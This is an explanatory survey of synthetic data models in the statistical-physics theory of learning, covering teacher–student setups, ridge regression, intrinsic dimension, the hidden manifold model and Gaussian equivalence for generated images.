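# Structured synthetic data for the theory of learning: models of realistic data and their limits

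## What does a synthetic data model leave out when every input value is drawn independently?

In the theory of machine learning, a synthetic data model is an explicit probabilistic rule for generating inputs and their labels. Researchers use these models to study learning, whereas engineers generate "synthetic data" to enlarge a training set. The simplest model, and for decades the standard one, draws each component of the input, such as a pixel in an image, independently of the others. In real photographs and sentences, the components depend on one another. Theorists have therefore built richer models, including ones based on hidden low-dimensional surfaces, trained image generators and random grammars, while trying to keep the mathematics solvable.

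Researchers use synthetic data models because they know the distribution the data comes from. They most want to know the generalisation error, also called test error, which is the average error of a trained model on fresh examples from the same distribution. For real images, an experimenter can estimate this error on pictures held back from training, but calculating it in advance requires the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody knows for photographs. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) make this point about CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*.

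One way to avoid the problem is to prove guarantees that hold for every distribution. Such guarantees are safe but pessimistic, because they must also cover cases where the labels are random and there is no rule to find. Krzakala, a physicist and co-author of Goldt's paper, wrote in conference slides that physicists dislike worst-case analysis and study models of data instead.

### Teacher and student

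Most of these models use the teacher–student setup. A fixed function, the teacher, labels the inputs, and a second model, the student, trains on the labelled examples to reproduce the teacher's labels. In the canonical version, the teacher is a neural network with random weights, and each input component is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Inputs whose components are drawn independently, whether Gaussian or not, are called independent inputs. Their distribution is also called a factorised prior, because the probability of the whole input is a product with one factor per component.

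The setup came out of statistical physics in the late 1980s. Goldt and colleagues credit it to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida. Krzakala's slides list Gardner and Derrida's 1989 work alongside work by Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and by Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989). *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) covered both rules that the student's architecture can represent exactly and rules that it cannot.

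In an example from Engel and Van den Broeck's textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, the student is a perceptron, a model that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. It receives two ten-digit binary numbers, coded as 20 values of ±1, and should output +1 when the first number is larger. An untrained perceptron is wrong half the time, but its error is small after a few hundred random examples, out of about a million possible inputs. A plot of error against the number of training examples is a learning curve, and the number of examples needed to reach a given error is the sample complexity. Engel and Van den Broeck choose each digit by a fair coin toss and use similarly simple distributions throughout the book.

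Independence makes the error easy to calculate. Suppose teacher and student are both perceptrons and the inputs are independent Gaussians. Each perceptron splits the input space along a flat boundary perpendicular to its weight vector, and the two disagree only on inputs that fall between the boundaries. Inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance of disagreement is the angle between the weight vectors divided by π. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, write this as arccos(r)/π, where the overlap r is the cosine of that angle. The error therefore depends on the student's weights only through r. It is 0.5 when r is 0, about 0.14 when r is 0.9, and about 0.045 when r is 0.99.

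The remaining step is to find r after training on n examples in d dimensions. Physicists do this in the proportional limit, where n and d both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. In this limit, differences between random training sets average out, and a few averages such as r determine the error. These averages are called order parameters, a term from the physics of materials. In *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, Aubin (2020) says that a main reason for applying physics to neural networks is the hope that so few quantities suffice.

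When the input components are independent, the large-d calculation depends only on the first two moments of each component, whether the components are Gaussian, coin tosses, or drawn from any other distribution. Lucibello and Malatesta leave this result as an exercise. It follows from the central limit theorem, because teacher and student use the input only through weighted sums of many components, and a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term. The model is therefore insensitive to the shape of a single pixel's distribution, and it has no dependence between pixels by construction.

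Theoretical studies still assume independent inputs when the network itself is hard to analyse. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) uses standard Gaussian inputs, with a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) proposes using hidden-manifold, hierarchical and non-Gaussian data to test which of its findings hold beyond isotropic Gaussian inputs.

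### Least squares, where correlations make no difference

How much the missing structure matters depends on the learning method, and linear regression already shows two quite different answers. Let the label be a linear function of a d-dimensional Gaussian input plus noise of variance σ². Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on n training examples. Its excess error is the part of the test error above σ², the level that no predictor can beat. On average, for n > d + 1, this excess is exactly

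σ²d / (n − d − 1).

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give a short proof in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*. X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For a given X, the fitted coefficients scatter around the true ones with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the excess error is σ² times the trace of C(XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is C⁻¹/(n − d − 1). C therefore cancels, leaving the trace of the identity matrix, which is d, and the average excess error is σ²d/(n − d − 1).

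Because of that cancellation, the learning curve is the same for every invertible covariance. This can also be shown without averaging over matrices. Multiplying independent Gaussian inputs by an invertible matrix produces correlated inputs, and least squares compensates for any such multiplication by changing its coefficients, so its predictions stay the same.

The formula grows without limit as n comes down towards d + 1. When there are barely more examples than coefficients, the inputs in the sample hardly vary along some direction, and the fit greatly amplifies the noise there. When n is below d, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest, and with it the error falls again as n moves below the peak. Here the covariance does matter, because stretching the axes changes which vector is shortest. This error curve later became famous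 as double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to an experiment on artificial data by Vallet and colleagues in 1989 and a calculation by Opper and colleagues in 1990. The peak depends on the method as much as on the data, since linear support vector machines improved steadily with no peak in the early studies that the paper cites.

Changing the shape of the input distribution alters the error even when the covariance is held fixed. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated three input distributions with the same covariance in five dimensions. At n = 12, the excess error was 35% above the Gaussian formula for heavy-tailed inputs and 10% below it for inputs built from uniform coordinates. By n = 95, these gaps had shrunk to 7% and 2%. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that the excess error is at least σ²d/(n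 − d + 1) for every input distribution, which limits how much a favourable distribution can reduce it. For d = 100 and σ² = 1, this lower bound is close to the Gaussian formula.

| Training examples n | Excess error, Gaussian inputs | Lower bound, any inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Gaussian inputs are therefore close to the easiest case for least squares, and Mourtada found no corresponding upper bound on the error for harder cases. If the inputs have a positive probability of falling in some lower-dimensional subspace, the worst-case error is infinite, because the whole training set can fall in that subspace and give no information about the directions perpendicular to it.

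### Ridge regression, where the covariance spectrum takes over

The covariance matters as soon as the method treats some directions differently from others. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training error, equal to λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. Let ωᵢ be the variance of the inputs along the i-th principal direction; together the ωᵢ form the covariance spectrum. Along that direction the penalty multiplies the fitted coefficient by roughly ωᵢ/(ωᵢ + λ). The factor is close to 1 where the inputs vary much more than λ and close to 0 where they vary much less. Summing the factors gives the effective dimension,

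d_eff(λ) = Σᵢ ωᵢ/(ωᵢ + λ).

*Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) compares random inputs with the simpler setting of fixed inputs, where the noise adds at most σ²d_eff/n to the error. This bound does not contain the raw dimension d. Mourtada notes that ridge bounds in general do not contain d either, and depend instead on the spectrum and the size of the true coefficients.

With d = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 990 if every ωᵢ equals 1, as for independent inputs of unit variance, and about 15 if ωᵢ = i⁻². With σ² = 1 and 2,000 examples, the noise adds at most about 0.5 in the first case and 0.0075 in the second. Part of the gap comes from total variance, which is 1,000 for the flat spectrum and 1.64 for the decaying one. But a flat spectrum scaled down to the same total variance as the decaying one still has an effective dimension of about 141, roughly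 nine times that of the decaying spectrum.

A steep covariance spectrum helps ridge regression only if the label depends on high-variance directions, which the penalty shrinks least. If the useful signal is in low-variance directions, ridge regression suppresses it along with the noise. Something similar holds for networks trained by gradient descent. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) reports that earlier work on Gaussian inputs with one direction of enlarged variance found a drastic drop in sample complexity when that direction aligns with the target. A realistic data model therefore has to match how labels depend on inputs, as well as the distribution of the inputs.

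### What real data have

The most visible omission is correlation between input values. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a few broad patterns of light and dark account for much of the variation among images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the covariance has a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) attributes to these eigenvalues a mismatch between its theory and experiment on small training sets.

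Covariance does not capture every dependence between input values. For example, if two independent fair coin tosses take the values ±1 and a third value is their product, the covariance matrix is the same as for three independent tosses, yet any two of the values determine the third. Edges and textures in images involve many pixels at once, and covariance misses part of that structure.

Images and language also have a nested structure, in which strokes form letters, letters form words, and words form phrases. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) studies a simplified version. A value of ±1 at the top of a binary tree passes to two children, each of which copies it with a small chance of a flip, and this repeats down to the bottom row, which is the input. Two bottom values correlate more strongly the closer their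 common ancestor is. A single flip just below the top reverses the signal in half the input. No single random event can do this when the input values are drawn independently.

Text has two more features that independent Gaussian inputs lack. A sentence uses a few dozen words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and most pairs of words almost never appear together, whereas every component of a Gaussian vector is nonzero in every example. Word frequencies are also heavy-tailed, with a few very common words and a very long list of rare ones, and some theorists regard this pattern as a cause of power-law learning curves. Independent Gaussian components produce almost no exceptional examples. For instance, the squared length of an input with 1,000 unit-variance components is typically within about 45 of 1,000.

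### Intrinsic dimension

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but almost every setting of those pixels looks like static. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the region the data occupy. For handwriting, those coordinates would include slant, stroke width and loop size.

Researchers commonly estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If n points fill a region of dimension D, the typical distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/D), so halving it takes 2^D times as many points. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured this shrinkage and obtained dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 values each. Goldt and colleagues quote 14 and 35 from earlier literature.

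The low intrinsic dimensions of MNIST and CIFAR10 resolve a puzzle about learning curves. Spigler and colleagues found that the error of kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples, falls roughly as n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR10, where n is the number of training examples. Under their teacher–student theory, error that falls as n^(−β) in D dimensions requires a target function with about βD/2 derivatives. Using the pixel count for D would require more than 150 derivatives for both data sets, which is hard to believe, whereas using the intrinsic dimension requires about three for MNIST and two for CIFAR10.

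The exact estimates are less reliable than the finding that they are far below the pixel count. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) lists three estimates for each data set, 37, 13 and 29 for MNIST and 9, 26 and 28 for CIFAR10, so which data set has the higher estimate depends on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between 8 and 15, and one gave 85. On photographs of a sculpted face that varied in only three ways, two for the camera and one for the light, the same eight estimators gave values from 3.5 to 26. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites an accurate reconstruction of MNIST digits from five numbers, fewer than any of the digit estimates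 above.

Estimates are more consistent within a single method. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) applied one estimator to a range of image collections and found the same ranking by intrinsic dimension at each of the estimator's three settings. It also tested the estimator on images from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. A single number per data set may still be too crude, because *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that intrinsic dimension varies between classes within a data set, and in all but one data set the variation was more than sampling error could explain.

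### Independence one level down

Most structured models still draw values independently, but these values are latent variables, hidden quantities from which the model computes the visible input, the label or both. The input values then depend on one another because of how they are computed from the latent variables. The hidden manifold model of Goldt and colleagues draws independent Gaussian coordinates, mixes them with a fixed matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each result. Random grammars choose each rule independently, and the pieces of the input depend on one another because they result from the same choices.

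Independent draws keep the calculations possible but limit the structure a model can contain. The physics methods rely on averaging over many independent terms, so in the hidden manifold model the number of latent coordinates must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the tractable models "relatively tame" for this reason. Their own tree, with 1,024 values in the bottom row, has only ten levels below the top, and the few variables near the top influence everything beneath them. Averaging cannot remove the randomness of so few variables, however large the input becomes.

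## How can data near a hidden low-dimensional surface be analysed exactly?

In the hidden manifold model, the input values are correlated, but theorists can still calculate the error of a network trained on them. Goldt and colleagues generate each example in three steps.

1. Draw D independent standard Gaussian numbers c₁, …, c_D. These latent coordinates, written together as **c**, give the position of the example on the hidden surface.
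2. Multiply **c** by a fixed D × N matrix F and divide by √D, which gives N numbers u₁, …, u_N. Apply a nonlinear function f to each of them. The results xᵢ = f(uᵢ) are the input, so in one line x = f(**c**F/√D).
3. Give **c**, rather than x, to a two-layer teacher network with M hidden units. Its output is the label.

D is usually smaller than N, so without f the inputs would lie on a flat D-dimensional sheet in N-dimensional space. A smooth f bends that sheet into a curved surface. The same formula describes a one-layer version of the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to turn random numbers into realistic images. The labels depend on **c** because the class of a photograph depends on what it shows, and hardly at all on the exact value of any one pixel.

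The student is a two-layer network with K hidden units, and it receives only x and the label. Its k-th hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, λ_k = (1/√N) Σᵢ w_ki xᵢ, and applies an activation function g. The output adds up the results with second-layer weights v_k. The teacher does the same with its own weights, its own activation function g̃ and the latent coordinates, starting from the sums ν_m = (1/√D) Σᵣ w̃_mr cᵣ. These weighted sums are called pre-activations, and the test error depends on the data only through them:

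error = ½ E[(Σ_k v_k g(λ_k) − Σ_m ṽ_m g̃(ν_m))²].

An average over N-dimensional inputs has become an average over K + M numbers, provided that their joint distribution is known.

### Why correlated inputs seem to block the calculation

For independent inputs, the central limit theorem makes all K + M pre-activations jointly Gaussian, and the error can be calculated from their covariances. In the hidden manifold model, the teacher's pre-activations are still Gaussian because each is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian coordinates. But the student's pre-activations are sums of N terms f(uᵢ) that all depend on the same D coordinates, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. The inputs are also not Gaussian. For example, when f is the sign function, every input value is +1 or −1.

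Goldt and colleagues found that the pre-activations nevertheless become jointly Gaussian when N and D grow together at a fixed ratio. They call this the Gaussian equivalence property. It works because the uᵢ are only weakly correlated: each has variance 1, and the covariance of any two is of order 1/√D. Three averages over a standard Gaussian variable u then contain everything that matters about f:

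a = E[f(u)],  b = E[u f(u)],  c = E[f(u)²].

(The plain c is a single number, unlike the latent vector **c**.) To see why three numbers are enough, split f(u) into a constant a, a linear part bu and a remainder that is uncorrelated with u. The remainder has variance c − a² − b². If two of the uᵢ have a small correlation ε, their linear parts add b²ε to the covariance of the two inputs, while their remainders add only terms of order ε² and smaller. The remainders therefore behave almost like independent noise. For the purpose of computing weighted sums, the inputs are interchangeable with

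xᵢ ≈ a + b uᵢ + √(c − a² − b²) zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables.

If f = sign, then a = 0 by symmetry, b is the average of |u|, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and c = 1 because the square of a sign is 1. The input behaves like a linear signal of variance 2/π ≈ 0.64 plus noise of variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, so the noise amplitude is about 0.60. The approximation is very accurate even for modest D. At ε = 0.1, a typical correlation for D = 100, the exact covariance of two signs, (2/π) arcsin ε, is 0.06377, and the approximation b²ε gives 0.06366.

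Goldt and colleagues print the equation without the square root in the noise term. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) gives the correct form. Without the root, the noise in the sign example would have a variance of only 0.13, and the total variance of each input would be 0.77 instead of 1.

Any two functions f with the same a, b and c give the same learning curves. Adding real noise to the inputs changes only the size of the noise term. If f is even, as u² − 1 is, then b is zero, so the equivalent inputs contain no signal and the student learns nothing in this limit.

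### The covariances and the balance condition

Write S_kr = (1/√N) Σᵢ w_ki F_ri for the overlap between the weights of student unit k and the r-th row of F, which is the pattern that latent coordinate r imprints on the inputs. The covariances of the pre-activations are then

Cov(λ_k, λ_l) = (c − a² − b²) W_kl + b² L_kl,

Cov(λ_k, ν_m) = (b/D) Σᵣ S_kr w̃_mr.

W_kl is the average of w_ki w_li over the N inputs, and L_kl is the average of S_kr S_lr over the D latent coordinates. The noise contribution therefore depends on the overlap of the student's raw weights, and the signal contribution depends on their overlap after projection onto the latent coordinates.

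Gaussian equivalence can fail for some choices of the student's weights. For example, if f = sign and a hidden unit puts all its weight on a single input, its pre-activation takes only two values, so it is not Gaussian. Goldt and colleagues therefore assume that individual weights stay of order 1 and add a balance condition, which requires S_kr, and similar sums containing products of several weights and several entries of F, to stay of order 1 as N grows. Suppose N = 10,000 and all weights and all entries of F are ±1. Random student weights then give an S_kr of about 1 in size, while a student unit that copies one row of F gives 100 and violates the condition.

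Learning is still possible under this condition. The teacher's weights are spread over all D coordinates, so the covariance between λ_k and ν_m is a sum of D small terms, and an overlap of order 1 with each coordinate is enough to make it large. D must grow in proportion to N both for this reason and to keep the uᵢ weakly correlated.

The original derivation computed the moments of the pre-activations up to the fourth and left the higher ones to a later proof. For one-layer generators, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved a bound on the distance between the true distribution of the pre-activations and the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If F is random and f is an odd function, the distance shrinks as 1/√N. If f is not odd, the student's weights must also avoid the direction in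 which they are all equal. This extra condition applies to the rectified linear function (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. The theorem also requires f to be smooth, or at least to have a bounded slope. As stated, it therefore does not cover the standard worked example, f = sign, which jumps at zero, although a simulation of that example with D = 800 and N = 8,000 agreed with the theory.

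### From Gaussian pre-activations to learning curves

Goldt and colleagues train the student by single-pass stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm draws a new example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error on it, and never uses it again. Because the new example is independent of the current weights, Gaussian equivalence applies at every step.

The order parameters are the covariances above, the covariances of the teacher's pre-activations, which never change, and the second-layer weights. One step changes each order parameter by an amount of order 1/N. Over N steps the random parts average out, so the number of examples divided by N acts as a continuous time t, and the order parameters follow deterministic differential equations. The simplest of these is the one for the second layer. With learning rate η,

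dv_k/dt = η (Σ_m ṽ_m E[g(λ_k) g̃(ν_m)] − Σ_j v_j E[g(λ_k) g(λ_j)]).

The first sum is the correlation between the output of hidden unit k and the label, and the second is the correlation between that output and the student's current prediction. The weight v_k stops changing when the two are equal. Every expectation is an integral over two Gaussian variables, so it depends only on the order parameters. The integrals have closed-form expressions for the S-shaped activation function that the paper mostly uses.

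The first layer is harder, because the correlations between inputs couple the latent coordinates. The change in the overlaps S_kr depends on those overlaps multiplied by the D × D matrix Ω = FFᵀ/N. The change in that product depends on Ω², and so on without end. The way out is to describe the overlaps in the basis of eigenvectors of Ω. Along each eigenvector, the overlap follows an equation that contains only its own eigenvalue ρ, the teacher's weight in that direction and the global order parameters. The covariance between student and teacher then becomes an integral over the eigenvalues:

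Cov(λ_k, ν_m) = b ∫ p(ρ) r_km(ρ, t) dρ.

Here p(ρ) is the density of the eigenvalues and r_km(ρ, t) is the contribution of directions with eigenvalue ρ. For a random F, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution from random matrix theory. They lie between (1 − √(D/N))² and (1 + √(D/N))². With D = 100 and N = 10,000, that range is 0.81 to 1.21, so all directions evolve at similar speeds.

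Goldt and colleagues compared the equations with one training run at that size, using two hidden units in both student and teacher. They started the equations from the run's initial weights, and the predicted test error, covariances and second-layer weights all matched the simulated ones. The equations were just as accurate when F was a Hadamard matrix, a fixed table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows, instead of a random matrix. The Hadamard matrix also gave a slightly lower test error. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues later simplified the equations so that they depend on the generator only through the covariances of the inputs with one another and with the latent coordinates. This made it possible to extend the analysis to deep trained generators.

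### What the student learns first

In the run with two hidden units, each student unit correlated about equally with both teacher units until about t = 10, or 100,000 examples. The student units then specialised, each becoming strongly correlated with one teacher unit and only weakly with the other, and the correlation between the two student units fell.

Before specialisation, the hidden units all do the same job, so the student performs no better than a network with a single hidden unit. This state is a saddle point of the equations. Training approaches it, stays near it for a while and eventually moves away. Goldt and colleagues searched for fixed points from 1,000 random starting values and found only two types, the unspecialised saddle and the specialised solution. They had no proof that training always reaches the specialised solution, so they checked the predicted final errors against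 simulations.

The same mechanism makes students learn simple functions before complicated ones. When the teacher had ten hidden units, students of every width first reached roughly the error of the one-unit student. The wider students then improved further, and the widest reached the lowest error. Networks trained to classify MNIST digits as odd or even showed the same order, as did networks trained on two-class versions of CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). With ReLU hidden units, the progression remained but varied much more between runs, and some runs stayed at a poor solution for a long time.

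Plateaus and specialisation also occur with independent Gaussian inputs, which weakens this match with real images as evidence for the hidden manifold. A second experiment does distinguish hidden-manifold data from Gaussian inputs. Arpit and colleagues had trained 100 networks on CIFAR10 from different starting weights, each for one pass through the images, and counted how many networks classified each image correctly. Some images were classified correctly by every network and others by none. Goldt and colleagues repeated this with synthetic data and found consistently easy and hard examples in hidden-manifold data but not in independent Gaussian inputs. These examples remained when the teacher labelled the structured inputs x instead of the latent coordinates **c**, so they do not depend on the labels being a function of **c**. They disappeared when the labels were shuffled, as they did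 for real images.

The learning rate has very little effect on the final error, as long as it is small enough for training to work, whereas with independent inputs and noisy labels the final error is proportional to the learning rate. Extra hidden units help a lot until the student has as many as the teacher, since each new unit can specialise on another teacher unit. Beyond that, several student units specialise on the same teacher unit and in effect provide several estimates of the same quantity, which helps only a little, and less than it does with independent inputs.

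### Why the error grows with the latent dimension

A student trained directly on **c** could reproduce the teacher perfectly, but one trained on x has to recover the teacher's pre-activations from noisy inputs. This noise averages out less when there are more latent coordinates per input dimension, and Goldt and colleagues found that the final error rises with D/N. Their simulations came closer to the theoretical curve as D increased from 25 to 200, and a simplified version of the theory was accurate for D/N up to about 0.2.

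The effect is easy to calculate in the equivalent model for a linear classifier with unlimited training data, when the label is the sign of a single teacher pre-activation ν. Let s = (D/N)(c − a² − b²)/b², the noise-to-signal ratio per latent coordinate. Along a direction with eigenvalue ρ, the noise makes a fraction s/(s + ρ) of the variance of ν unrecoverable. Let U be the average of this fraction over the eigenvalues. The overlap between the classifier and the teacher is then √(1 − U), and the probability of a wrong label is arccos(√(1 − U))/π, the same formula as for two perceptrons.

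| D/N | Lowest error, f = erf | Lowest error, f = sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.0325 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.186 |

The function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, keeps far more of the signal than the sign function does, with noise making up 9% of the input variance instead of 36%. For erf at D/N = 0.1, Gerace and colleagues found that the error levels off at 0.0325 as the number of examples grows, which agrees with this calculation. Real image collections are near the top row, since the intrinsic dimensions that Goldt and colleagues quote give a D/N of about 0.018 for MNIST and 0.011 for CIFAR10. These limits apply to linear classifiers, and Gerace and colleagues left open whether a network with hidden units could get below them.

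### Training repeatedly on a fixed data set

Most image classifiers are trained on the same examples many times, so their weights depend on every training example and the argument that each new example is independent of the weights no longer holds. Gerace and colleagues solved this case for a simpler student with one layer of trained weights, fitted to n examples from the hidden manifold model by minimising a convex loss plus a ridge penalty.

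They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. It starts from a probability distribution over weight vectors that gives higher probability to those with low loss and can be sharpened until only the best one remains. The typical error follows from the average, over random data sets, of the logarithm of this distribution's normalising constant Z. That average is intractable, but the average of Zʳ is manageable when r is a whole number, because it describes r copies of the student that share one data set. Gaussian equivalence makes the pre-activations of all the copies jointly Gaussian, assuming the copies satisfy the balance condition. Extending the formula from whole numbers to r close to zero then gives the average of the logarithm.

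That last step has no general justification, so the result was a conjecture, but the early evidence for it was strong. With only 200 latent coordinates, the formula agreed with simulations on both the original data and the equivalent Gaussian data. According to Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, Dhifallah and Lu proved the formula later in 2020.

The same mathematics covers the random features method, which engineers use as a fast approximation to kernel methods. Here **c** is the observed data, x = f(**c**F/√D) is the output of a fixed first layer, and the student trains only the layer on top. This setup also describes wide neural networks whose weights hardly change during training. N is now the number of features, which the engineer chooses and can make much larger than D.

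Gerace and colleagues used the formula to study double descent. For the square loss, the error again peaks where the number of features equals the number of examples. For the logistic loss, a standard choice in classification, it peaks where a flat boundary can first separate the two classes in the training set. With nearly independent inputs and effectively random labels, this happens when there are half as many features as examples, a classical result by Cover. Correlations make the classes easier to separate, so the peak moves to fewer features. At three examples per latent coordinate, with the best penalty and unlimited features, the error is about 0.16 for the logistic loss and 0.17 for the square loss.

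The formula depends on F only through the eigenvalues of FFᵀ. It therefore explains why engineers had already found that random features work better when the matrix has perpendicular rows or columns than when it is random Gaussian. Perpendicular features reach the error of the full kernel method with fewer features.

For data on a hidden manifold, the number of examples n needed to learn depends mainly on the manifold's dimension D. When D/N is small, where N is the input dimension, a linear classifier with square loss generalises well once n is roughly as large as D, even though n is still below N.

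### Relaxing the assumptions

The model's latent coordinates are Gaussian. In *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions*, Bae and Jeong (2024) instead drew them from mixtures of up to 16 Gaussians with different means, with D = 500 and N = 1,000. Training runs departed from the equations for the Gaussian case, and the gap widened as the means moved apart. After Bae and Jeong rescaled each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, the runs converged to the Gaussian prediction. Much of the discrepancy therefore came from the mean and variance of the coordinates, which are easy to correct, and little from the shape of their distribution.

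When the weights align strongly with a few directions in the data, the balance condition fails, but a partial form of equivalence can still hold. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) separates out the component of the data along a few dominant directions. With this component held fixed, replacing the rest with a Gaussian substitute gives the same error.

The assumption that the student uses each example once is realistic for large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or twice. In other settings, it can lead to wrong conclusions even about what a network can learn. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* cites two studies in which reusing examples let two-layer networks learn directions that are hard to find in a single pass.

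The hidden layer also has to stay small. The equations track an overlap for every pair of hidden units, so a student and a teacher with 1,000 hidden units each have a million overlaps between them. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* studies hidden layers that grow in proportion to the input size, and replaces the individual overlaps with their distribution. Early in training, two kinds of average are enough to describe how the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. They stop being enough at specialisation, when individual student units align with individual teacher units. The paper estimates when that happens but has no small closed set of equations for what follows.

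## Does the theory predict learning on generated and real images?

The one-layer generator of the hidden manifold model produces inputs that look like noise when its matrix F is random. Generators that produce recognisable pictures have several layers, with weights trained on photographs. In 2020, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues conjectured that Gaussian equivalence extends to these deeper generators. Their deep hidden manifold model keeps the independent Gaussian latent coordinates and the two-layer teacher that computes the label from them, but replaces the one-layer generator with a deep network.

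### Trained image generators

The deep Gaussian equivalence conjecture covers two-layer student networks trained by single-pass stochastic gradient descent, and student models with one trained layer fitted to a fixed data set. Under the conjecture, the pre-activations of teacher and student become jointly Gaussian as the numbers of latent coordinates, inputs and training examples grow together. The teacher's weights must be independent random numbers, and the inputs must be weakly correlated, though the conjecture does not define weak correlation precisely.

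The equations require only two covariance matrices, one among the inputs and one between the inputs and the latent coordinates. Anyone with the generator can estimate both from many samples, however complicated the network is.

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues proved the equivalence only for one-layer generators. For deeper generators, they estimated the two matrices, calculated the test error and compared it with simulations. Their first deep generator was dcGAN, a standard five-layer convolutional network that turns 100 latent coordinates into 3,072 output values, the size of a CIFAR10 image. They gave it random weights and trained a student with two hidden units on its outputs. The test error and the order parameters in a single training run stayed close to the predicted curves, so depth alone does not break the equivalence.

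The second generator was a dcGAN trained on greyscale images from CIFAR100, which is like CIFAR10 but has 100 classes. The student here was logistic regression on random features, fitted to a fixed data set. The predicted errors matched the simulated ones for several ratios of features to pixels.

The third was a normalising flow, a generator built entirely from invertible steps, so it has as many latent coordinates as outputs (3,072). This is closer to the limit in the conjecture than the dcGAN's 100 latent coordinates. The flow had about 6.3 million parameters and was trained on CIFAR10. The equations again agreed with a run of single-pass training.

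In all three tests, a teacher with random weights labelled the images from their latent coordinates. The images in the last two tests were realistic, but the labels were unrelated to their content.

*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites a later proof of deep Gaussian equivalence, but notes that every such result requires the features or the training examples to be at most weakly correlated. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that equivalence can also fail for random features in other scaling limits.

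### The Gaussian covariate model

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) models the features directly, without a generator. Each example consists of two vectors, **u** with p components and **v** with d components. The teacher computes the label from **u**, and the student receives only **v**. When the model is applied to images, both vectors represent the same image. For example, **v** could be the pixel values and **u** the activity of a network's hidden layer.

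The model assumes that **u** and **v** are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so three covariance matrices describe them completely:

- Ψ contains the covariances of the teacher's features with one another.
- Ω contains the covariances of the student's features with one another.
- Φ contains the covariances between the teacher's features and the student's.

Let t = **θ**·**u**/√p be the teacher's weighted sum and s = **w**·**v**/√d the student's. In ridge regression the label is t itself, the prediction is s, and the test error is the average of (s − t)². Expanding the square gives

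error = ρ + q − 2m,

where ρ = E[t²], q = E[s²] and m = E[ts]. (Here ρ is a variance, whereas in the hidden manifold equations it was an eigenvalue.) The first term, ρ, is the variance of the labels, which is also the error of a student that always predicts zero. The second, q, is the variance of the student's predictions. It equals **w**ᵀΩ**w**/d, and on its own it adds to the error. The covariance m between predictions and labels is the only term that reduces the error. If ρ = 1, q = 0.6 and m = 0.7, for instance, the error is 0.2.

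Loureiro and colleagues proved a set of equations that give q and m after training, for any convex loss, in the limit where n, p and d grow together. The replica method leads to the same equations. They depend on the eigenvalues of Ω and on how strongly the student's features correlate with the label along each eigenvector. For the square loss they imply a simple relation between test and training error:

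test error = training error / (1 − d_eff/n)².

d_eff is the effective dimension defined earlier for ridge regression, calculated from the eigenvalues of Ω at an enlarged penalty that the equations determine. If d_eff is half the number of examples, the test error is four times the training error.

For classification, the label is the sign of t and the prediction is the sign of s. The perceptron formula then gives the probability of a wrong answer, with m/√(ρq) as the overlap.

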